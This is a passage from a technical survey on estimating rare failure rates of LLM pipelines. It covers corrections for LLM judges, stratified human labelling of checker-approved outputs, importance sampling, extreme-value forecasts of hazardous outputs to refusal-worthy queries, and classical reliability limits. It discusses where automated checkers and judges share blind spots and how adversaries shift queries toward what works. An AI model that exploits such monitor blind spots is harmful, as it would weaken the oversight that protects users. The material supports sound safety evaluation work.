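The first four terms measure how well the three rates fit the human-labelled cases, and the last two measure how well they fit the judge's flags on the other cases. An algorithm adjusts the three rates step by step to maximise the total. Whenever the TPR or FPR leaves its permitted range, the algorithm moves it back to the nearest limit.

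The limits are 75% Beta credible intervals calculated from the human-labelled cases. If the judge flags 8 of 10 failures and 50 of 990 good outputs, the TPR must lie between 60% and 88% and the FPR between 4.3% and 6.0%. More human labels give tighter limits. An earlier workshop version, *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, instead took its limits from known bounds on the judge's performance.

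Without limits, the method is as precise as PPI++ in large samples. The limits reduce the variance further but can introduce bias. Shen and colleagues analyse this trade-off for the extreme case in which the tester fixes each error rate at a single value. In the running example, fixing them at their true values would cut the variance to 49% of the variance from counting, compared with 91% for PPI++. But fixing the FPR one percentage point too high would lower the estimated failure rate by about 0.67 points, when the true rate is only 1%. The same error in the TPR would lower it by less than 0.01 points.

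Fixing the FPR therefore helps here only if the fixed value is within about 0.3 points of the true one. The 1,000 human labels estimate the FPR with a standard error of 0.7 points, so the tester would need better information from another source. Restricting the FPR to an interval leaves more room for error than fixing it at a single value, but Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover limits that come from the same labels as the estimate.

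The method was tested on datasets with complete human labels by repeatedly hiding most of the labels and comparing each estimate with the rate in the full data. One test estimated the error rate of a small model that classified online comments as toxic or not, with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge. Another used SafeRLHF, a set of model responses with safety labels, to estimate the share of unsafe responses from Alpaca-7B, with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge. In both tests, the mean squared error was up to roughly 9% lower than with PPI++ and similar methods.

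A stratified version sorts outputs into three equal groups by the judge's confidence, estimates all three rates separately in each group, and averages the failure rates. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 23% on the comments and 30% on SafeRLHF, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce. A 9% reduction is equivalent to having about 10% more human labels, and a 30% reduction to having about 43% more.

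The method is less accurate than its unconstrained version when the limits are wrong and data are plentiful, because more data reduces the variance but not the bias. It can also be very inaccurate when failures are rare. The table compares the typical error (the root mean squared error) of the method with that of counting failures in the human labels, in simulations by Shen and colleagues. Both use 100 human labels, and their method also uses 10,000 judge labels.

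| True failure rate | Counting | Constrained, TPR 99% and FPR 1% | Constrained, TPR 70% and FPR 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 points | 1.3 points | 4.8 points |
| 2% | 1.4 points | 1.2 points | 4.8 points |
| 1% | 1.0 points | 7.7 points | 7.2 points |

At a true rate of 1%, the estimates averaged only 1.8%, so the large error comes from a small share of runs in which the estimate was tens of points too high. Shen and colleagues note that a human-labelled sample with very few failures gives the model little information for separating the three rates. Counting is safer at this sample size for a pipeline with a failure rate near 1%.

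### Judging outputs that a checker has approved

All these corrections assume that the human-labelled cases resemble the outputs whose failure rate the tester wants to estimate. Raw candidates don't meet this assumption, because every released failure is one that the checker missed. If the judge tends to miss some of the same failures as the checker, it will miss a larger share of released failures than of bad candidates in general, as a repeated check does in Han's model.

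Suppose the judge flags 80% of all bad candidates but only 40% of released failures. With a true failure rate of 1% and an FPR of 5%, it flags 5.35% of released outputs. A Rogan–Gladen correction that assumes 80% sensitivity gives a failure rate of 0.47%, less than half the true rate. The FPR can change too, because a judge that resembles the checker will raise fewer false alarms on good outputs that the checker approved. If the judge flags 4% of these but the correction still assumes 5%, the corrected failure rate is −0.9%.

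Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan–Gladen over prediction-powered inference when the labelled cases have a different failure rate from the test data. This advice relies on the judge's error rates being the same in both sets, and a checker can change them. Prediction-powered inference is no safer when the labels come from raw candidates. For example, at a base rate of 20%, this judge's false alarms and misses cancel out, so the measured overcount is zero and the estimate stays at 5.35%.

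*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with one shared set of judge error rates can reverse their ranking. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the shared correction made Gemma appear 33 points worse, with an interval of 19 to 49 points. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly ranked Gemma higher, but overestimated its lead at 15 points.

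Using a different model or supplying new evidence can improve a judge for the same reasons it can improve an additional check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) advises directly measuring how much a judge's errors overlap with those of the model under review. In a checked pipeline, their overlap with the checker's errors matters too. The tester has to estimate any judge's error rates from human labels on released outputs.

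### Choosing which released outputs to label

To collect these labels, the tester runs the finished pipeline on prompts that resemble real use, keeps one released output per prompt, and has the judge label them all. People then label a random sample of all these outputs, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample includes outputs the judge didn't flag because some of those are failures too. In the example, people who labeled only the flagged outputs would find at most 80 of the 100 failures and learn nothing about the other 20.

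A better plan is to sample flagged and unflagged outputs at different rates and weight the results by the size of each group:

F = (share flagged) × (failure rate among flagged) + (share unflagged) × (failure rate among unflagged)

Choi and colleagues use this estimator with groups based on a model's stated confidence. It needs no assumption about the judge's accuracy, because it relies only on random sampling within each group. The estimate is most precise when the number of labels in each group is proportional to the group's share of outputs times √(f(1 − f)), where f is the group's failure rate. In the example, f is 13.9% among flagged outputs and 0.2% among unflagged ones, so about 30% of the labels should go to the flagged 6% of outputs.

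| Division of 1,000 human labels | Standard error if the judge catches 80% of released failures | Standard error if it catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Random, ignoring the judge | 0.31 points | 0.31 points |
| In proportion to group size | 0.30 points | 0.31 points |
| 300 flagged, 700 unflagged | 0.20 points | 0.30 points |
| 500 flagged, 500 unflagged | 0.22 points | 0.34 points |

With the 300–700 split, 1,000 labels give as precise an estimate as about 2,400 random ones, a far larger gain than PPI++ gives with the same judge. If the judge misses most released failures, this split is still no worse than random sampling, but an even split is worse.

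Oversampling a small group helps only if it contains a large share of the failures. When Choi and colleagues divided 200 labels equally among confidence groups of very different sizes, the typical error was 4.6 points. Dividing them in proportion to group size reduced it to 2.5, while a simple random sample would have given about 2.8. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) applies the prediction-powered correction within each group. This can help if the judge also gives a score that separates likely failures from the rest.

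A tester who can label only a fixed number of outputs can start with a small random pilot of released outputs to estimate the judge's FPR and the failure rate among flagged outputs. A pilot of 200 contains only about two failures, too few to show how many the judge misses, so most of the remaining labels should go to unflagged outputs. It is best to fix the split between flagged and unflagged outputs before the main round of labelling. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most prediction-powered methods for evaluating AI assume that the choice of cases does not depend on earlier human labels.

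Even with a good split, the failures the judge misses remain the main source of uncertainty. The 700 unflagged outputs in the example contain one or two failures on average and none about 23% of the time. If none are found, the failure rate in that group could still be as high as 0.43% at 95% confidence, which could add 0.4 points to the pipeline's overall rate.

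## Estimating failures too rare to count

The relative standard error of a counted failure rate is about 1/√x for x failures, so getting it down to 10% requires about 100 failures. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, finding that many requires about ten million independent released outputs. If a person needs a minute to label each one, labelling them all takes 83 years of full-time work. Even showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 outputs without a failure, or two and a half years of labelling.

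A tester can learn more from each test by choosing inputs that cause failures more often, or by measuring how close each input comes to causing one. Prior information can also help. Each approach adds assumptions that matter more as the failure rate falls.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling tests risky inputs more often than users send them, then gives each failure less weight to compensate. Let P(z) be the probability that a user sends input z, and Q(z) the probability that the tester picks it. With N tests, and y equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

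F = (1/N) Σ yᵢ P(zᵢ)/Q(zᵢ)

This estimate is unbiased as long as the tester has some chance of picking every input that can fail.

Suppose 2% of the questions to a benefits chatbot concern one particular allowance, 1% of the answers to those questions are wrong, and all other answers are right. The failure rate is 0.02%, and 10,000 ordinary tests would find about two failures. If half of the 10,000 tests concerned the allowance instead, they would find about 50. Each counts as 0.02/0.5, or 0.04, of a failure, so the estimate is 50 × 0.04/10,000, or 0.02% again. The relative standard error falls from 71% to 14%. Ordinary sampling would need 250,000 tests to match that.

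The weights are large for inputs that the tester picks less often than users do. In this example, one unexpected failure on another topic would count as 1.96 failures, which would nearly double the estimate.

### Learning where failures concentrate

A tester rarely knows the risky inputs in advance. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, find them with the cross-entropy method, an algorithm that gradually shifts the sampling towards inputs that have failed. They used nine templates based on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. Each template has blanks for names, objects and numbers, which gives about 100,000 versions of the problem. A formula calculates the right answer to each version, so nobody has to label the results.

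The model answers each problem several times, and the most common answer counts as its final one. A wrong majority or a tie is a failure. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of problems, at first with every value of every blank equally likely.
2. Keep the problems that the model failed, and weight each by P/Q.
3. For each blank, calculate the weighted share of failures that each value accounts for, and move the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way towards those shares.
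4. Repeat for ten rounds, then mix the learned distribution with ordinary sampling, which supplies 10%, 30% or 50% of the draws.

The ordinary draws in the last step limit the weights. If they make up 10% of the sample, no failure can have a weight above 10.

The method works if failures are concentrated, and in these experiments they often were:

| Model | Value in the problem | Share of problems | Share of failures |
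|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1 cup of water in a ratio | 6.7% | 86% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning effort | the fraction 2/7 | 3.2% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | a field of 35 units | 11% | 81% |

In the failures behind these figures, Qwen often converted cups to teaspoons when the problem did not call for it, and gpt-oss repeatedly calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

The savings in test problems ranged from none to a factor of 156. With the most votes per problem and 10% ordinary draws, the median saving across the 17 combinations of model and template was a factor of 4.6.

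The largest saving came from Gemini's errors on a single product, 35 × 43. Voting removes random errors and leaves systematic ones, which are easier to target. With 16 votes per problem, the published measures of concentration imply that nearly all of Gemini's failures on that template involved this product. It appears in one problem in 540, and the overall failure rate was 0.095%, so the majority answer to those problems was wrong about half the time. With only four votes, the failure rate was 0.87%, so this product could explain at most about a fifth of the failures, and the saving was a factor of just 1.06.

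Checks in a pipeline might concentrate failures similarly, because they let through the kinds of errors they cannot detect. But Kim and colleagues did not test checked pipelines, and they expect the method to work less well without voting.

### How far the savings can be trusted

To measure coverage, Kim and colleagues repeated each estimate 100 times and counted how many of the 99% intervals contained the true rate. They calculated savings only for settings where at least 98 did, and reported the best trade-off between interval width and number of tests. A method with a true coverage of 97% would pass this filter about 42% of the time. A tester with a new pipeline cannot apply the filter because it requires knowing the true rate.

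That true rate was also the rate among saved answers. The experiments drew from a pool of 16 to 40 saved answers per problem because generating fresh ones for every repetition would have cost too much. The coverage results therefore don't account for any difference between the saved answers and what the model would generate if run again.

The method has not yet measured a failure rate as low as the one in the paper's title. Five-nines reliability means a failure rate of 0.001%, but the lowest rate Kim and colleagues estimated was 0.017%. They excluded 9 of the 27 combinations of model and template because these produced no failures on the whole set of problems. For combinations without failures, they give an upper limit of 0.00053%, which is the 99% limit for a million tests without a failure. Since each template has only about 100,000 problems, many of the million tests reused saved answers.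 If each problem counts as one independent test, the limit is about ten times higher.

The search is hard to start because the algorithm learns nothing from a batch without failures. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, an ordinary batch of 10,000 problems has about a 10% chance of containing one. The tester has to find the first failures by ordinary sampling or already have some idea where they are.

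Concentrating on known failures also makes it easier to miss others. Suppose a model always fails on one further problem in 100,000, and the learned distribution gives it zero probability. If 10% of 100,000 tests are ordinary draws, the tester has a 90% chance of missing this problem, compared with 37% if all the tests are ordinary draws. The estimate is still unbiased over many repetitions of the evaluation, because the few repetitions that include the problem overestimate its effect. But most repetitions would give a failure rate that is too low, with a misleadingly narrow interval.

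The calculation also requires the probability of every input in real use. Kim and colleagues could set these probabilities themselves by making all versions of a problem equally likely. Free-form questions have no such probabilities to draw on, so the method suits pipelines with structured inputs, such as forms, better than open-ended chatbots.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A test that records only success or failure can hardly distinguish a query that fails one time in a thousand from one that never fails. Jones and colleagues instead measure the probability that the model produces a specified bad output for each query. They then use the highest probabilities in a small sample of queries to forecast the highest in a much larger sample.

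They convert each probability p into a score, s = −ln(−ln p), which increases with p. A result from the theory of extreme values suggests that, for many distributions, the highest scores follow a straight line:

ln(share of queries scoring above s) = A − Bs

The method fits A and B by least squares to the ten highest scores. The score that one query in k exceeds is then (A + ln k)/B, and converting it back gives a probability.

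Suppose that, among 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest failure probability is 10⁻⁶ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. Along a line through these two points, the size of the exponent shrinks by a third each time the query becomes ten times rarer, from 6 to 4, then to 2.67 and 1.78. The riskiest query in 10,000 should therefore have a failure probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%.

In this example, the average failure probability over all queries would be about 1.3 in a million. More than 90% of it would come from queries rarer than one in a thousand, and a sample of 1,000 would not include most of these. Averaging the measured probabilities would therefore usually underestimate the failure rate.

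### Testing the forecasts on larger samples

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues used requests for hazardous information that the models should refuse. They split a large set of generated queries into small samples of 100 to 1,000 and separate larger samples of 10,000 to 90,000. They used each small sample to forecast the highest probability in a larger one. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution to all the scores, so ordinary queries largely determined its forecast for the riskiest ones.

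| | Tail fit | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability: mean log error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Highest probability: share of underestimates | 34% | 72% |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold: mean log error | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one bad output: mean log error | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The last two rows are for forecasts from 1,000 queries. A mean log error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50, and 2.4 to a factor of about 250. The tail fit is clearly better and errs on the safe side more often, but it is still imprecise. Its forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the mean error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

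More data helped only the tail fit. When the sample grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, the tail fit's log error for the share of risky queries fell from 0.84 to 0.76, while the log-normal fit's error rose from 3.31 to 4.04. A larger sample describes ordinary queries more precisely, but that doesn't help if the riskiest queries follow a different pattern.

In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specified text without sampling. A real failure can take many forms, so they also ran a smaller experiment that sampled 100 to 500 outputs for each of 10,000 queries and looked for a keyword. The mean log error was only 0.17, but the probabilities were much larger than in the other tests. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would fail more than half the time.

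Repeated sampling needs accurate automatic labels. Sampling 100 outputs for each of 1,000 queries produces 100,000 outputs to label. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of good outputs would give almost every query an apparent failure probability of at least 1% and hide the differences that the method relies on.

A tester could calculate a checked pipeline's failure probability on each prompt from the error rates of its components. Suppose the generator fails on a prompt 5% of the time, and each of three required checks approves 10% of those failures and all good responses. The average-rate estimator then gives a failure probability of about 0.005% on that prompt, which would take tens of thousands of runs to measure directly. The tail fit could then use such values from many prompts. Nobody seems to have tested this combination. A blind spot would make the calculated values too low.

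The forecasts by Jones and colleagues cover deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, and they have no uncertainty intervals. Each forecast relies on ten queries, so a different sample can change the fitted line considerably.

### What prior information can add

Bayesian methods let a tester count evidence from outside the test. For example, using a Beta(1, 10,001) prior for the failure rate has the same effect as starting with a uniform prior and then observing 10,000 outputs without a failure. The difficulty is showing that the outside evidence justifies a prior that strong.

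Performance on related tasks is one source of evidence about rare failures. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents HIP-LLM, which groups tasks into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as basic Python. Each subdomain has its own success rate, but the rates within a domain come from a shared Beta distribution, so results in one subdomain influence the estimates for the others.

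If u is the average failure rate in the domain and v measures how similar its subdomains are, the estimate for a subdomain with x failures in N tests is

(x + uv)/(N + v)

Suppose a chatbot has no failures in 100 questions about visas, and its results on related topics suggest u = 0.5% and v = 200. The estimated failure rate on visa questions is then 1/300, or 0.33%, compared with 0.98% from a uniform prior. But if visa questions are unusually difficult, the results on other topics could make the chatbot look safer than it is.

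In HIP-LLM, u and v have prior distributions of their own, and the assessor gives a range for each number that defines them, so the output is a band of possible results instead of a single distribution. Choosing the ranges takes care. In one example, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues translate a belief that reliability is between 80% and 90% into ranges for two parameters, but some values in those ranges imply an average reliability of only 67%.

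Their experiments also give no evidence about rare failures. They tested four models on coding and reading benchmarks, with error rates between 9% and 58%. At those rates, a few hundred tests produce enough failures that the prior has little effect on the result. When testing finds no failures, the prior can determine most of the result.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show how much. They start with a prior that treats all failure rates per hour as equally plausible. After T hours without a failure, the probability that a system will run for another H hours without one is

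T/(T + H)

A system that has worked for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of working for another 1,000. Similarly, if we assume a uniform prior on the failure rate, a pipeline that has produced 1,000 outputs without a failure has an almost exactly even chance of producing another 1,000 without one.

A stronger prior supports a stronger claim, but the prior supplies most of the confidence. In one of their examples, an assessor wants a 50% chance that a system will run for a million hours without failing, after a test of only 1,000 hours. The prior already gives the system a 46% chance before the test, and a failure-free test raises this only to 50%.

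Experience with earlier systems is not enough to justify such a prior. If a team's last ten pipelines all met a strict target, and the team had no other information about its chance of success, the probability that the next one will meet it is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92%. An 8% chance of missing the target is far too high to support a claim of one failure in a million. The calculation also assumes that the new pipeline resembles the old ones and that the team knows the old ones met their targets.

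### The classical limits of testing

Engineers debated these problems long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered aircraft software that was allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy would run for more than a million years on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

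Their argument depends on how quickly tests can run. If a system receives only one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time before the first failure is 16 days. Language model pipelines are often closer to this case, because their failure targets are usually set per output and many tests can run at once. Generating 300,000 outputs may be affordable even if labelling them by hand is not.

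Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that faster computers have made very large simulated tests feasible, but that confidence then depends on the test software and on the program that automatically labels each result as correct or incorrect.

Dividing the system into parts that fail more often doesn't avoid the problem either. Engineers had hoped to do this by running several independently written programs and taking a majority vote. If each of three programs fails on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, two fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli argue that a tester can confirm this figure only by measuring how often the programs fail together, which takes as much testing as measuring the failure rate of the complete system.

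Suppose two checks each miss one bad candidate in 1,000. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same candidate one time in a million, but the true rate might be one in 20,000. A test with 5,000 bad candidates would then have a 78% chance of finding no shared miss, even though the estimate that assumes independence is 50 times too low.

We have good reason to expect shared failures. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program each ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that separately written programs can still fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Han's model of checks has the same structure.

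Butler and Finelli also object to extrapolation. An experiment at moderate failure rates can show that a statistical model is wrong, but it cannot show that the model is right at rates too low to observe. This is a serious objection to the one-in-a-trillion predictions for the maths and password tasks. It applies less to forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues, which they compared with larger samples, but it would apply if those forecasts were extended from thousands of queries to billions.

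Rare failures remain hard to estimate even when engineers fix every fault that a test finds. The frequent faults appear first, so later ones take longer to find, and fixing them improves the system less. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, engineers corrected each fault as it appeared. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. A correction can also introduce a new fault, which makes earlier clean results weaker evidence about the revised system.

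The failure rate that testing can support depends on the system, the evidence available and how much testing is practical, so there is no fixed limit. Littlewood and Strigini reject the limits that others have attributed to them, such as a failure probability of one in 10,000. Their 1993 paper suggests designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need extreme reliability. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry at the time did not allow a safety case to assume that critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so safety also had to come from separate protection.

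### When the inputs change

A failure rate applies to a particular mix of inputs, and when failures are rare, a change in that mix can matter more than any statistical error. If the test left out a kind of prompt that makes up 0.1% of real prompts, and 1% of the outputs for those prompts are wrong, the omitted prompts add 1 in 100,000 to the failure rate. This would double the rate of a pipeline that had only just met a target of 1 in 100,000, and running more of the same tests would not detect the increase.

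With importance sampling, a tester can update the estimate without new tests when the mix of questions changes, if the new probabilities are known. In the benefits example, suppose questions about the allowance rise from 2% to 10% of the total. Each of the 50 failures then counts as 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, of a failure, and the estimate rises from 0.02% to 0.1%. But reweighting cannot account for kinds of questions that the tester never sampled, and it is imprecise for those sampled only a few times.

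HIP-LLM can make a similar adjustment because it weights each subdomain by how often users need it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues changed the mix of two reading benchmarks, BoolQ and the harder RACE-H. Based on the measured accuracies, raising the share of RACE-H from 10% to 90% increases GPT-4o's failure rate from 12.7% to 41.2%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's only from 10.6% to 15.4%. The new weights correct for a change in how often people ask about each topic, but not for harder questions within a topic. HIP-LLM also assumes that each task starts a new session, so it does not describe agents whose earlier steps affect later ones.

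Tail forecasts are harder to adjust. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and did not study what happens when they don't. If all the riskiest queries become ten times as common, the forecast for 100,000 queries applies to 10,000. In the earlier example, the highest failure probability among 10,000 queries would then rise from 0.2% to 1.7%. But people trying to make a model fail won't keep to the old distribution, because they change their queries according to what works. Jones and colleagues suggest basing the forecast on queries from past use or a small trial, then updating it with real queries after deployment.
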